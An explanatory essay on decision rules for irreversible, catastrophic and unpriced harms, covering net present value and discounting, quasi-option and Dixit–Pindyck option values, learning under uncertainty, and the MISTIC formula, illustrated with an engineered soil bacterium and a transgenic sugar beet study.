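# Decision rules for irreversible catastrophic risk when harms cannot be priced

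## Irreversible, catastrophic and unpriced harm

Decision rules for irreversible catastrophic risk are procedures for deciding whether and when to take a step that nobody can undo and that might cause enormous harm nobody can credibly price. Economists developed some of the earliest rules in the 1970s for choices such as whether to log an old forest. Lawyers and regulators later faced the same problem with climate change, new crops and other technologies. Cost-benefit analysis, the usual tool for public decisions, works poorly in such cases, and each alternative requires different knowledge.

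Suppose a company asks a regulator to approve an engineered soil bacterium that lets farmers use less fertiliser. Based on field trials, the estimated saving is $100 million a year. Once released, the bacterium will spread beyond the farms that use it, and no known method would remove it. It might have no other effect, or it might displace native soil organisms across a region, and nobody can say what that would cost. The regulator can approve it now or wait five years while ecologists study it.

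The possible harm here is permanent, could be very large, and has no price. These are three separate problems, though discussions of precaution often treat them as one. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) gives permanence and size separate principles. The first recommends paying to keep the option of preventing irreversible harm later, and the second recommends special precautions against the worst case when harm could be catastrophic.

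### Three properties that come apart

A loss is irreversible, in the useful sense of the word, if it remains after the action causing it has stopped or if people could undo it only at prohibitive cost. In a broader sense, everything is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that a person who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Even in the narrower sense, irreversibility is a matter of degree. OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives the example of a cleared primary forest, where a secondary forest may grow back and look much the same but differ ecologically. So it helps to ask what restoration would cost and how long it would take, as well as whether it is possible.

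A loss can be irreversible without being large or hard to price. If a power company installs a scrubber, a device that strips sulphur from chimney gas, and the pollution later proves harmless, the company cannot recover its money, but the loss is modest and the amount is known. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but does not call for a special principle. A catastrophe can also be reversible and possible to price. If a storm flattens an evacuated city, builders can rebuild it at a cost that insurers can estimate.

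Harm can also be unpriced without being permanent or vast. Power stations that draw cooling water from rivers kill fish. The Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, says in *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once valued only the fish that people would otherwise have caught and sold, under 20% of those killed. The EPA gave the rest no monetary value, but a common species can recover once the pumps stop.

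Irreversibility and catastrophe interact because permanence can turn a moderate harm into a catastrophic one, which is why Sunstein describes irreversibility, on one reading, as an amplifier of seriousness. For example, at a 3% discount rate, a $1 billion loss that recurs every year forever is equivalent to a single loss of about $33 billion today.

### The ordinary rule

The standard cost-benefit rule appears in OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised*, guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget. The analyst puts a money value on each benefit and cost, converts future amounts to present ones, and subtracts costs from benefits. The result is the net present value:

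NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the expected (probability-weighted average) benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate. A programme is generally worth having if its total is positive and not if it is negative.

The bacterium's benefit of $100 million a year forever is worth about $3.3 billion today at a 3% discount rate, or $1.4 billion at 7%. Suppose someone could price the ecological damage at $200 billion in present value. If the chance of that damage is 1%, the expected loss is $2 billion, and the regulator approves the bacterium at the 3% rate. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is $4 billion, and the regulator refuses.

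The present value of a distant loss depends heavily on the discount rate. In *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, the economist Robert Pindyck (2006) calculates that $100 arriving in 50 years is worth about $37 today at 2% and $14 at 4%. If it arrives in 100 years, it is worth about $14 and $2, respectively. A $1 trillion loss a century away counts as $138 billion today at 2%, $52 billion at 3%, and a little over $1 billion at 7%.

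There is also no settled discount rate. OMB long suggested 3% and 7% for regulatory analysis. In 2023 it moved to a default of 2%, after proposing 1.7% in draft, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. An executive order from President Trump then revoked the 2023 guidance and reinstated the 2003 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. Pindyck adds that uncertainty about the correct rate lowers the rate an analyst should use, which matters for distant harms. If 2% and 4% are equally likely, the average present value of $100 in a century is $7.89, whereas discounting at the average rate of 3% gives $5.20. The effective rate is about 2.6%, and it falls further as the horizon lengthens.

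To include deaths, analysts use the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, and does not put a price on any particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $117 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $11.7 million to prevent one expected death. Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life* cites New York Times reporting that the EPA used roughly this figure, adjusted for inflation, for about thirty years.

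### Where the rule breaks

The rule fails when harm is irreversible because the usual calculation compares acting now with never acting, and leaves out acting later. For the bacterium, waiting five years would forgo savings worth about $458 million at a 3% discount rate. The calculation leaves out the benefit of waiting, which is that the regulator can approve the release if ecologists find no problem and refuse it if they find a serious one. If they find a serious problem after an early release, nobody can recall the bacterium. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open option value.

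Pindyck stresses two limits on this argument. First, irreversibility matters only under uncertainty, because someone who knew every future benefit and cost would have nothing to regret. Second, both acting and failing to act can be irreversible. Money spent on scrubbers cannot be recovered, which biases an analysis that ignores the option to wait towards requiring them, but lasting damage to lakes and forests biases the same analysis against requiring them. The net bias depends on the case.

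Catastrophic harm creates a different problem. Damage often stays slight up to some threshold and then becomes severe, so the damage at the average outcome can be a poor guide to the average damage. Suppose a pollutant will reach a level of 2 with 80% probability and 7 with 20% probability, and that it does nothing below 5 but costs $500 billion above it. The average level is 3, which causes no damage, but the average damage is $100 billion. An analyst who uses only the average level would miss all of that damage. Pindyck complains that in climate policy, nobody knows where the threshold lies.

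The value of a statistical life also stops making sense when applied to human extinction. Multiplying $11.7 million by eight billion people gives about $94 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. People's willingness to pay for tiny reductions in risk cannot support a figure that large. Livermore (2022) adds in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that even a correct sum over everyone alive would omit the future lives that extinction prevents.

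But Livermore thinks the larger obstacle in the United States is institutional. Agencies choose what to regulate, and the White House office that checks their cost-benefit analyses mostly reacts to the proposals they send. A decision to do nothing about pandemics, asteroids or advanced artificial intelligence therefore isn't subject to cost-benefit review, whereas an agency has to make a decision about the bacterium because someone has applied for approval.

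A benefit with no price adds nothing to the total in a cost-benefit analysis, and the omission is easy to miss. In its economic analysis of new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines, EPA (2026) estimated that the tightened limits would cost $19.4 million in present value at a 3% discount rate. It also relaxed the limit for some large, efficient turbines, which it estimated would save $53.2 million to $106.4 million at 3%, or $21.5 million to $43.0 million at 7%. Based on those figures, the agency called the rule cost saving.

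The EPA reported the nitrogen oxides themselves, which help form harmful fine particles and ozone, in tons rather than dollars. Its yearly estimates through 2032 add up to anywhere from about 765 tons less pollution to 220 tons more, depending on how many of the efficient turbines companies build. The savings include fuel over each turbine's assumed thirty-year life, but the emissions estimates stop in 2032. Someone who reads only the dollar total learns that the rule saves money but cannot tell whether it makes the air cleaner or dirtier.

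### Risk and uncertainty

The calculations so far took probabilities as given. Following the economist Frank Knight, many writers reserve "risk" for cases where people can assign probabilities to the outcomes and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. An insurer setting premiums for house fires faces risk, since it can estimate probabilities from decades of claims, but the regulator has no earlier releases of this bacterium to base an estimate on.

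The regulator could ask ecologists for their best guesses at the probability of the damage. If one answers 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, the expected loss from $200 billion of damage is $2 billion on the first answer and $20 million on the second. An average of the two would depend on whom the regulator asked and how much weight each got. Some decision theorists reply that anyone willing to bet on an outcome already has a probability for it, so true uncertainty never arises. Even if that holds for one person, it gives a public body no reason to prefer one expert's bets to another's, and the ordinary rule can't be applied without agreed probabilities.

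The OECD observes that waiting may bring better information about the probabilities themselves, so there can be a case for delay even while they are unknown. Unknown probabilities are a different problem from missing prices. A town may know from long records that a valley floods once a century but have no price for the ancient burial ground there. Conversely, a bank may know exactly how much a new kind of fraud would cost it but have no idea how likely the fraud is.

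### Why a price is missing

Some harms cannot be priced because nobody has measured what would be lost. The OECD notes that scientists have yet to screen many millions of species for the information they hold, so any value for a forest that contains them is partly a guess. The soil organisms in the regulator's region have not been screened either. Research could provide at least some of the missing information, which makes delay worth considering.

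In other cases people have measured the harm but dispute the methods. In 2024 the EPA expected tighter limits on fine particles to bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits by 2032, according to the campaign group Human Rights Watch in *US Will Stop Considering Pollution’s Cost to Health* (2026). In January 2026 the agency stopped putting money values on the health effects of fine particles and ozone. It said earlier figures had given "a false sense of precision", Hirji reports in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*. Joseph Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under President Biden, answered that it could publish a range, as it had done before.

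Goffman has the stronger argument. Uncertainty about whether a benefit is $10 billion or $46 billion is a reason to publish both figures and check whether the decision changes between them. Researchers outside the agency have continued to price the harm. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published by Resources for the Future, estimates that repealing vehicle and power-plant standards would cause about $780 billion in air-pollution harm.

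Some people refuse in principle to trade such losses against money. Sunstein draws on environmental ethics for the view that a lost species of tiger is incommensurable with money, meaning that people do not value the two along a single scale and that no payment replaces the animal. He notes that incommensurable does not mean infinitely valuable, since people love their friends but will pay only so much to visit them. Precautions may also destroy things that money cannot replace. The objection therefore changes how a decision-maker should think about the loss but does not settle what to do.

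An EPA spokesperson moved between these last two positions when she defended the change. The agency had blamed imprecise estimates, but she told the New York Times, in a remark Lubin quotes, that "dollars and cents don't define their worth". Better studies or a range that reflects the uncertainty will help if the problem is imprecision, but if the objection is to pricing health at all, the agency needs some other way to weigh illness against fuel savings, such as a fixed limit on pollution.

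### What each procedure requires

The same diagnosis applies to the bacterium. If the harm has not been measured, the analyst should study it before release, or work backwards from the benefits to the largest harm they could justify. If methods conflict, the analyst can test whether any value in the disputed range would change the decision. If people refuse to trade away the thing at risk, that suggests using rules that protect it directly and count the cost of doing so. The table lists the knowledge each procedure requires.

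| Benefits | Probabilities | Size of the loss | Ability to wait | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Agreed | Priced | None, or nothing to learn | Net present value |
| Known for each outcome | Agreed | Priced for each outcome | Yes, with information on the way | Option valuation: count the value of waiting as a cost of acting now |
| Known, including how they vary over time | Not needed for the harm | Unknown | Yes | MISTIC (maximum incremental social tolerable irreversible cost): the largest irreversible cost at which immediate release is still optimal |
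| Known | Known if the size is missing | Known if the probability is missing | Not needed | Break-even analysis: solve for the missing number |
| Known | Agreed, even for extreme outcomes | Measurable as lost welfare | Not needed | Expected utility: average over welfare instead of money |
| Rough ranking is enough | None | Rough ranking is enough | Not needed | Maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad |
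| Measured for every outcome | None | Measured on the same scale as benefits | Not needed | Minimax regret: choose the option with the smallest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight |
| Cost of preservation known | None | Unpriced, with a known physical threshold | Not needed | Safe minimum standard: stay above the threshold unless the cost is unacceptably high |
| Partly known | Improving with each stage | Limited at each stage | Can stop between stages | Staged release |

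The regulator knows the benefits and can wait, but has neither a probability nor a size for the harm. Without those two numbers, the regulator cannot use net present value or expected utility. Simple break-even analysis can solve for only one missing number, so it works only if the regulator treats probability and size together as a single expected loss. Staged release is also doubtful, because a bacterium that spreads by itself may not stay within the area set for the first stage.

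## The value of waiting to learn

Net present value leaves out the regulator's third choice, which is to hold the soil bacterium back until ecologists know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed how to account for it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, as did Claude Henry in an article that year. Arrow and Fisher took up a complaint by Allen Kneese, who had reviewed studies of pollution damage and found that they treated random outcomes as certain.

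### Preserve now, decide later

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest form of the model. In each of two periods, a planner can develop a piece of land or preserve it. Development is permanent, so a planner who develops in the first period has no decision left in the second. The planner does not know at the start how valuable the land will be in each use, but finds out before the second period begins.

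Call the unknown fact θ. Let B₁ and B₂ be the net benefits in the two periods, in present value, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land, and let E stand for the average over all the values θ might take. Developing now is worth

V(now) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Preserving now and choosing after learning θ is worth

V(learn) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Many analysts take a shortcut, and Fisher admits that he has done so himself. They replace the uncertain benefits of each use with their average, then pick the use with the higher average:

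V(blind) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The two formulas for preserving differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. A planner who learns picks the better use for each value of θ, whereas a planner who relies on averages picks one use for all of them. Choosing case by case can never do worse on average (this is an instance of Jensen's inequality), so V(learn) is at least as large as V(blind). The shortcut does not change V(now), because development leaves nothing to choose. It therefore undervalues preservation but not development, which biases the decision towards the irreversible step. The quasi-option value measures the size of that error:

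Quasi-option value = V(learn) − V(blind)

OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its cost-benefit handbook, applies the model to a forest. Preserving the forest in both periods yields a total benefit of 320 if its ecology proves valuable and 60 if it does not. Preserving it for one period and then clearing it for farming yields 140 either way, and clearing it immediately yields 200. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. An analyst who uses averages would value preservation at 190 and clear the forest. But a planner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if not, which is worth 230 on average. Waiting is therefore the best choice, and the quasi-option value is 40, the difference between 230 and 190.

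### An $84 investment

Zhao's *Real Options and Environmental Economics* gives an example with an explicit cost of delay. A planner can spend $84 on a project that will pay either $5 or $15 a year forever, with equal probability. If the planner waits a year, they will know which. At 10% interest, a perpetual payment is worth ten times its yearly amount, so the project will be worth either $50 or $150.

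| Strategy | Value today if the project pays $5 | Value today if it pays $15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest now | −$34 | $66 | $16 |
| Invest in a year, whatever happens | −$30.91 | $60 | $14.55 |
| Wait a year, then invest only if it pays $15 | $0 | $60 | $30 |

Investing now has a positive net present value of $16, so the ordinary rule recommends it, but waiting is worth $30. The $14 difference is the Dixit–Pindyck option value, which is the gain from being able to postpone the decision instead of having to decide now or never.

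*The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2003) splits this gain into a part from learning and a part from delay alone. Learning lets the planner avoid a 50% chance of losing $34 a year from now, which is worth 0.5 × 34 / 1.1 = $15.45. This amount is the quasi-option value. A planner who waited a year, learned nothing and invested anyway would get $14.55 instead of $16. Mensink and Requate call that difference of −$1.45 the pure postponement value. The two parts add up to $14.

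The quasi-option value in this example depends only on the bad outcome. If the better payment were $25 a year instead of $15, learning would still be worth $15.45, because the planner would invest when the payment is high with or without the information. Investing now would then be worth $66, and a year's delay would cost $6. If investing now were worth more than $170, the delay would cost more than the information is worth.

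### Two option values, one dispute

Dixit and Pindyck wrote about firms deciding when to build factories, while Arrow, Fisher and Henry wrote about land. Fisher argued in a 1997 working paper, published in 2000, that the two option values were equivalent. He put the benefits from the land model into Dixit and Pindyck's formulas, subtracted one from the other, and got the quasi-option value. He reasoned that neither the option to postpone nor the information the planner will learn has value without the other.

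Mensink and Requate showed that the proof was flawed. Fisher's subtraction works only if a planner who expects to learn nothing would wait anyway. In Zhao's example, that planner would invest immediately for $16, so the $1.45 cost of delay doesn't cancel out. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Fisher conceded the point in 2005.

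Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) argue in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* that Fisher missed the cases where the two values differ, and that Mensink and Requate missed the cases where they coincide. The values would coincide if Zhao's project cost $110 instead of $84. Its net present value would be −$10, so a planner who expected to learn nothing would never invest. A planner who waited would invest only if the project paid $15, and that opportunity is worth 0.5 × 40 / 1.1 = $18.18 today. Both option values are then $18.18, because there is no profitable investment to delay.

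Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, found a relation that covers every case. It requires one more quantity, the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later without learning anything, compared with never acting. Let V(never) be the value of never acting, so that the net present value (NPV) is V(now) − V(never). The definitions are:

Simple option value = V(blind) − V(never)

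Dixit–Pindyck option value = max{V(learn), V(now)} − max{V(now), V(never)}

Traeger's relation is then:

Dixit–Pindyck option value = quasi-option value + simple option value − max{NPV, 0} − min{V(learn) − V(now), 0}

For Zhao's original project, this gives 15.45 + 14.55 − 16 − 0 = $14. The last term matters only when acting now is better than waiting. It keeps the Dixit–Pindyck value from falling below zero, since nobody has to use an option.

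Under Traeger's rule, the planner adds the simple option value to the quasi-option value and acts now only if the net present value is higher than that sum. Here the net present value is $16 and the sum is $30, so the rule favors waiting. An analyst who subtracted only the quasi-option value of $15.45 would invest immediately and give up the $14 gain from waiting.

A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify delay, either. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0 with equal probability. If waiting discounts future amounts to 60% of their face value, the quasi-option value is 0.3 and the simple option value is 0.6. Their sum of 0.9 is less than the net present value of 1, so the planner should invest now.

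The terminology varies between sources. Zhao calls the whole $30 the option value. OECD uses "quasi-option value" for a formula that matches Dixit and Pindyck's definition. OECD also warns against counting this value as another benefit of preservation, alongside timber or tourism. It is the gain from a better way of deciding, and a comparison of waiting with acting now already includes it.

The 2015 finance paper concludes that the quasi-option value has little use in applied work. Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value is the more direct guide to a decision but thinks that looking at its two parts separately explains the trade-off better. This point matters more for irreversible harm because the two parts depend on different evidence. Scientists can judge what a study is likely to reveal, while the loss from delay depends on the benefits people would forgo while waiting.

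### When waiting is worthwhile

Zhao lists the conditions under which waiting has value: the payoff must be uncertain, the planner must be able to learn by delaying, delay must be possible, and the investment must be irreversible or costly to reverse. The information must also arrive before the next decision and be able to change it. If Zhao's project paid either $9 or $15 a year, it would be worth at least $90, so the planner would spend the $84 either way. Learning which payment to expect would be worth nothing, and a year's delay would reduce the project's expected net value from $36 to $32.73.

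Waiting for information can be worthwhile even if the information will arrive late or is unlikely to arrive at all. In the original example, waiting is better than investing now if the answer takes seven years, but not if it takes eight. Waiting one year is worthwhile if the chance of getting the answer is above about 9%.

Waiting can be better even when the investment is partly reversible. Suppose the planner could sell a failed project after collecting its first $5 payment. Waiting would still be better unless the sale brought in at least $81 of the original $84. Even a small unrecoverable loss can justify delay when delay sacrifices little.

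The bacterium example shows how much the option to wait can change a decision. Suppose again that the bacterium might do $200 billion of damage, counted from the date of release, and that five years of research would settle whether it will. At a 3% discount rate, releasing it now would be worth about $1.3 billion if the chance of damage is 1%. Waiting, and releasing it only if it proves harmless, would be worth about $2.8 billion, after subtracting the $458 million in savings that farmers would lose during the delay. If the research had only a 50% chance of detecting a real danger, waiting would still be worth about $2 billion.

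If the chance of damage is 1 in 10,000, the regulator should release the bacterium immediately. Releasing it now and waiting to learn more are equally good at a chance of about 0.23%. A regulator who did not have the option to wait would accept a chance of up to about 1.7%, seven times as high. The figures for damage are illustrative, but the cost of delay depends only on the farmers' savings, which the regulator can estimate.

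Delay also has to be possible. A rival may release a similar product first, and some harms become visible only once people use a technology. When information arrives continuously instead of on a single date, the same reasoning gives a hurdle rate, the factor by which reversible benefits must exceed net irreversible costs for acting now to be optimal.

There is little evidence on how much quasi-option value matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But this uncertainty mattered much less than ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world.

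In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, Corrigan, Kling and Zhao told some people that they could vote again a year later. People offered less for the clean-up when they had that chance. Zhao puts the cost of committing early at 25% to 57% of what people would pay if they expected to learn nothing. For a 2008 version of the study with 158 respondents, the OECD puts it at more than 75% of average willingness to pay. These results suggest that people care about keeping their options open, but the estimates vary too much to provide a standard adjustment for other decisions.

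### Precaution also sinks costs

Zhao's planner loses money by investing too early. In environmental policy, the precaution itself may be irreversible, as with scrubbers. To explain whether irreversibility favors acting now or waiting, Pindyck asks what someone would regret after learning the truth.

Suppose a pollutant stays in the air for decades. If it proves less harmful than expected, the government can relax its limits, but if it proves worse, even a complete ban will take years to bring the concentration down. The possibility of bad news therefore justifies stricter limits now. But suppose the pollutant disappears quickly and the equipment that controls it lasts for decades. The government can tighten the limits if the pollutant proves worse than expected, and concentrations will soon fall, but if it proves harmless, companies are stuck with the equipment. In this case, the possibility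 of good news justifies looser limits now.

Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and money spent on equipment to cut emissions is hard to recover. In the studies that Pindyck surveyed in 2006, the sunk spending usually mattered more than the persistence of the gases. Charles Kolstad added learning to DICE, a model that links the economy and the climate, and found that only the irreversibility of the spending on equipment mattered. Warming built up slowly enough that governments could always make slightly larger cuts later, so the model favoured smaller cuts in the near term. Fisher and Narain reached a similar result in a two-period model.

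Those studies left out catastrophes, and including them can reverse the result. Clarke and Reed modelled a catastrophe that strikes at random and permanently reduces welfare to zero. In their model, people should pollute more before it strikes if its probability does not depend on pollution, because cutting pollution offers no protection, but they should cut pollution now if the probability rises steeply enough with it. Tsur and Zemel assumed that disaster strikes when pollution crosses an unknown threshold, and found that the best policy keeps pollution within fixed limits.

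Pindyck cautions that such studies mostly assume the catastrophe instead of inferring it from evidence. Even so, they show that an analyst needs to find out whether a precaution reduces the chance of catastrophe, and by how much, because a large possible loss does not justify a precaution that leaves its probability unchanged.

Refusing to release the bacterium requires no equipment purchases, but it still causes permanent losses. Farmers never recover the savings they miss during a five-year delay. If the extra fertiliser they use in the meantime does lasting damage to groundwater, an early release would have had an irreversible benefit, and the analyst should count the loss of that benefit against waiting.

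### When learning does not justify more caution

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for preservation. That result applies to an all-or-nothing choice that affects the future by removing an option. But many hazards, such as carbon dioxide in the air and asbestos in the lungs, build up gradually. People can choose how much fuel or asbestos to use, and each unit used today directly increases later damage. For such hazards, expecting to learn more can justify using either less or more now.

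Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, analyse a substance that people consume in two periods. Consumption is c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and a fraction δ of what people consumed in the first period remains toxic in the second. Each toxic unit does an unknown amount of damage, x. Before choosing c₂, people see a research result, y, that improves their estimate of x. They choose c₁ to maximise

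u(c₁) + E[max over c₂ of E[v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)) | y]]

Here u and v convert consumption into welfare in the two periods. The question is whether people should choose a lower c₁ if they expect the research to be more informative.

Larry Epstein gave a general answer in 1980. Let J(c₁, p) be the highest expected welfare people can achieve in the second period, given their first-period consumption c₁ and the probabilities p they assign to the possible levels of damage. The slope of J with respect to c₁ is the effect of one more unit of early consumption on later welfare. As Gollier and colleagues present the result, better information reduces the best choice of c₁ if and only if this slope is concave in p, and increases it if and only if the slope is convex in p.

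Better information spreads out the probabilities people will end up with, since good research moves them closer to certainty in one direction or the other. It does not change the average of those probabilities, because nobody can know in advance which way the research will point. If the slope of later welfare with respect to early consumption is concave in these probabilities, spreading them out lowers the slope's average. Early consumption then does more expected harm to later welfare, so people should consume less early on. The condition is exact but hard to use, because it is difficult to tell whether the slope is concave in a given problem.

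Gollier and colleagues found a condition that depends on preferences. Absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike risk. Prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how strongly they save in response to future risk. Better information justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion:

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

The condition reflects two opposing effects. Better information will let people target their sacrifices later, which is a reason to put them off. But people who plan to respond to research will consume heavily if the news is good, so they face a more variable future. Prudent people prepare for that by cutting back now. Early prevention is justified only if this precautionary effect outweighs the benefit of waiting.

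In the standard case of constant relative risk aversion γ, risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c at consumption c, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. A person with γ equal to 1 is indifferent between keeping their present consumption and a coin toss that would either double or halve it. With constant relative risk aversion, the prospect of learning therefore justifies more caution only if society prefers the coin toss, and it justifies less if society is more risk-averse than that person.

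Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible", and they find that adding an irreversibility constraint leaves the analysis basically the same. In a later book chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to preserve more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a weak economic basis. Their conclusion concerns only how much the prospect of new information should change what people do today. A large enough expected loss can still justify early prevention, even if no research is under way.

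The bacterium is closer to Arrow and Fisher's model, because the regulator faces a single decision about whether to release it. If farmers were applying a persistent chemical whose residue built up with each application, the regulator would need to check the condition on preferences before using future research as a reason for tighter limits.

### Signs of misuse

The value of waiting to learn can justify a delay only if someone is trying to learn. Suppose the regulator postpones the bacterium for five years but no one funds the ecologists. The regulator will then face the same decision again. If the chance of damage is 1%, the delay will have forgone $458 million in savings and gained $275 million by postponing the expected damage, for a net cost of about $183 million. If the regulator then asks for another five years on the same grounds, the delay has become a refusal that nobody has had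 to defend. A regulator who proposes waiting should be able to name the study, the date of its results, and a finding that would lead to approval.

Analysts may also count the spending that delay avoids but overlook the harm it causes. For example, the OECD describes people who want to postpone cuts in greenhouse gas emissions until climate science improves. Postponement avoids spending that might prove unnecessary, but warming and its damage increase in the meantime.

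Either mistake can serve someone's interests. Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that interested parties may exploit a lack of scientific evidence, and that governments can use precaution to disguise protectionism. A fertiliser manufacturer would benefit from every year that the bacterium stayed off the market, whether or not anyone was studying it.

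## How to compute the largest irreversible cost that benefits justify

The regulator can estimate what farmers would save with the soil bacterium but not what its spread would cost. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2003) had the same problem in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, where they asked whether the European Union had been right to stop approving genetically modified crops in 1998. They studied a sugar beet engineered to survive weedkiller. Nobody had priced its possible harms, such as the spread of its genes to wild relatives, so they computed how large the irreversible cost could be before immediate release stopped being the best choice. Scatasta, Wesseler and Nillesen later named this limit the MISTIC in *Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)*.

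### The procedure

The analyst starts with the reversible benefits, W, which are gains, net of reversible costs, that end when people stop using the technology. Demont and colleagues used a model of the sugar market to estimate how much European growers would gain per hectare each year. They assumed that adoption would follow an S-shaped curve:

Share of land using the crop in year t = ceiling / (1 + e^(−a − bt))

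The ceiling is the largest share that will ever use the crop, a sets the starting point, and b sets the speed. The yearly gain, w(t), follows a curve of the same shape. Discounting it at a rate μ, the return investors require for bearing this kind of risk, gives a single present value:

W = ∫₀^∞ w(t) e^(−μt) dt

The irreversible benefits, R, are the lasting harms that release avoids. For the beet, these benefits came from using less pesticide and driving the sprayer less often. Demont and colleagues valued the lasting harm from pesticide at €0.69 per kilogram of active ingredient and the harm from carbon dioxide at €77.40 per tonne. If a hectare needs one kilogram less pesticide and one fewer spraying, it contributes about €1.08 a year. The analyst adds up these amounts along the adoption curve and discounts them the same way as W.

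The next step is to estimate how fast W tends to grow, called its drift (α), and how much it fluctuates, called its volatility (σ). There is no record for a crop that nobody has grown, so Demont and colleagues used the gross margins (revenue less variable costs) of ordinary sugar beet from 1973 to 1995. If m is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the series, and σ is the standard deviation of those changes, then

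α = m + σ²/2

With an average change of 1% and a standard deviation of 20%, for example, the drift is 3%.

The analyst also needs the risk-free interest rate, r, and the difference between the required return and the drift, δ = μ − α. Demont and colleagues call δ the convenience yield. It measures what a year's delay costs as a share of W. These numbers determine β:

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

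The hurdle rate is β/(β − 1), and the MISTIC, written I*, is

I* = R + W / [β/(β − 1)]

Immediate release is optimal only if the actual irreversible cost, I, is no greater than I*.

### Where the hurdle rate comes from

Demont and colleagues assume that W follows geometric Brownian motion, the standard model of a share price:

dW = αW dt + σW dz

Over a short time dt, W grows by a predictable percentage, α dt, plus a random percentage, σ dz. dz has an average of zero and a variance of dt, and each shock is independent of the last. Because the shocks are proportional to W, W never falls below zero. If W starts at 100 with a drift of 3% and a volatility of 20%, it has about a two-in-three chance of being between 83 and 123 after one year, and between 59 and 208 after ten.

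Let F(W) be the value of the option to release. To find it, Demont and colleagues borrow a method from finance. They imagine a portfolio that holds the option and has sold short F′(W) units of an asset whose price moves exactly with W. The random movements in the two positions cancel out. Whoever sells the asset short must pay its owner δWF′(W) dt, and a portfolio without risk must earn the risk-free rate. Together with Itô's lemma, the rule for how a function of a random process changes, these conditions give a differential equation:

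½σ²W²F″(W) + (r − δ)WF′(W) − rF(W) = 0

Its general solution is a sum of two powers of W, one with an exponent above 1 and one with a negative exponent. The negative power would become infinite as W approached zero, but an option to release something without benefits is worth nothing, so that term must vanish. This leaves F(W) = AWᵝ, where A is a constant. Substituting it into the differential equation gives

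½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

The formula for β above is the positive root of this quadratic.

Two more conditions determine A and W*, the level of benefits at which the regulator should release. The first, value matching, reflects the fact that the regulator gives up the option at W* and receives the net value of release in exchange. The two must be equal:

A(W*)ᵝ = W* + R − I

The second, smooth pasting, requires the two values to have the same slope at W*. If they met at a kink, the regulator could do better by choosing a slightly different release point. The net value of release rises one for one with W, so

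βA(W*)ᵝ⁻¹ = 1

Multiplying both sides by W*/β shows that the option is worth W*/β at the moment of release. Value matching then becomes

W*/β = W* − (I − R)

and therefore

W* = [β/(β − 1)] × (I − R)

The benefits must cover both the net irreversible cost and the value of the option that release destroys. Solving for I instead of W* gives the MISTIC formula.

The derivation requires I to be greater than R, because otherwise waiting avoids no loss. R counts in full, whereas the hurdle rate reduces W. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens illustrate this in *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* with a farmer who needs a planting machine for a new beet, at a net cost of €1,600. Waiting a year to learn the price of beet is worth €636, while buying now is worth €400. If someone offers him a €500 grant that he keeps whatever happens, buying now is worth €900 and waiting €864, so he should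 buy now.

### An invented case

Suppose the risk-free rate is 4.5%, the required return 10.5% and the drift 3%, so that δ is 7.5%. Let W be 100 and R be 5. If volatility is 20%, then (r − δ)/σ² is −0.03/0.04, or −0.75, and

β = 0.5 + 0.75 + √(1.25² + 2.25) ≈ 3.20

The hurdle rate is 3.20/2.20, or about 1.45, and the MISTIC is 5 + 100/1.45, or about 74. The table shows the same calculation for other volatilities.

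| Volatility of benefits | β | Hurdle rate | MISTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.11 | 1.14 | 93 |
| 20% | 3.20 | 1.45 | 74 |
| 30% | 2.14 | 1.88 | 58 |
| 40% | 1.70 | 2.42 | 46 |

A regulator who had to decide now or never would accept an irreversible cost of up to 105, the sum of W and R.
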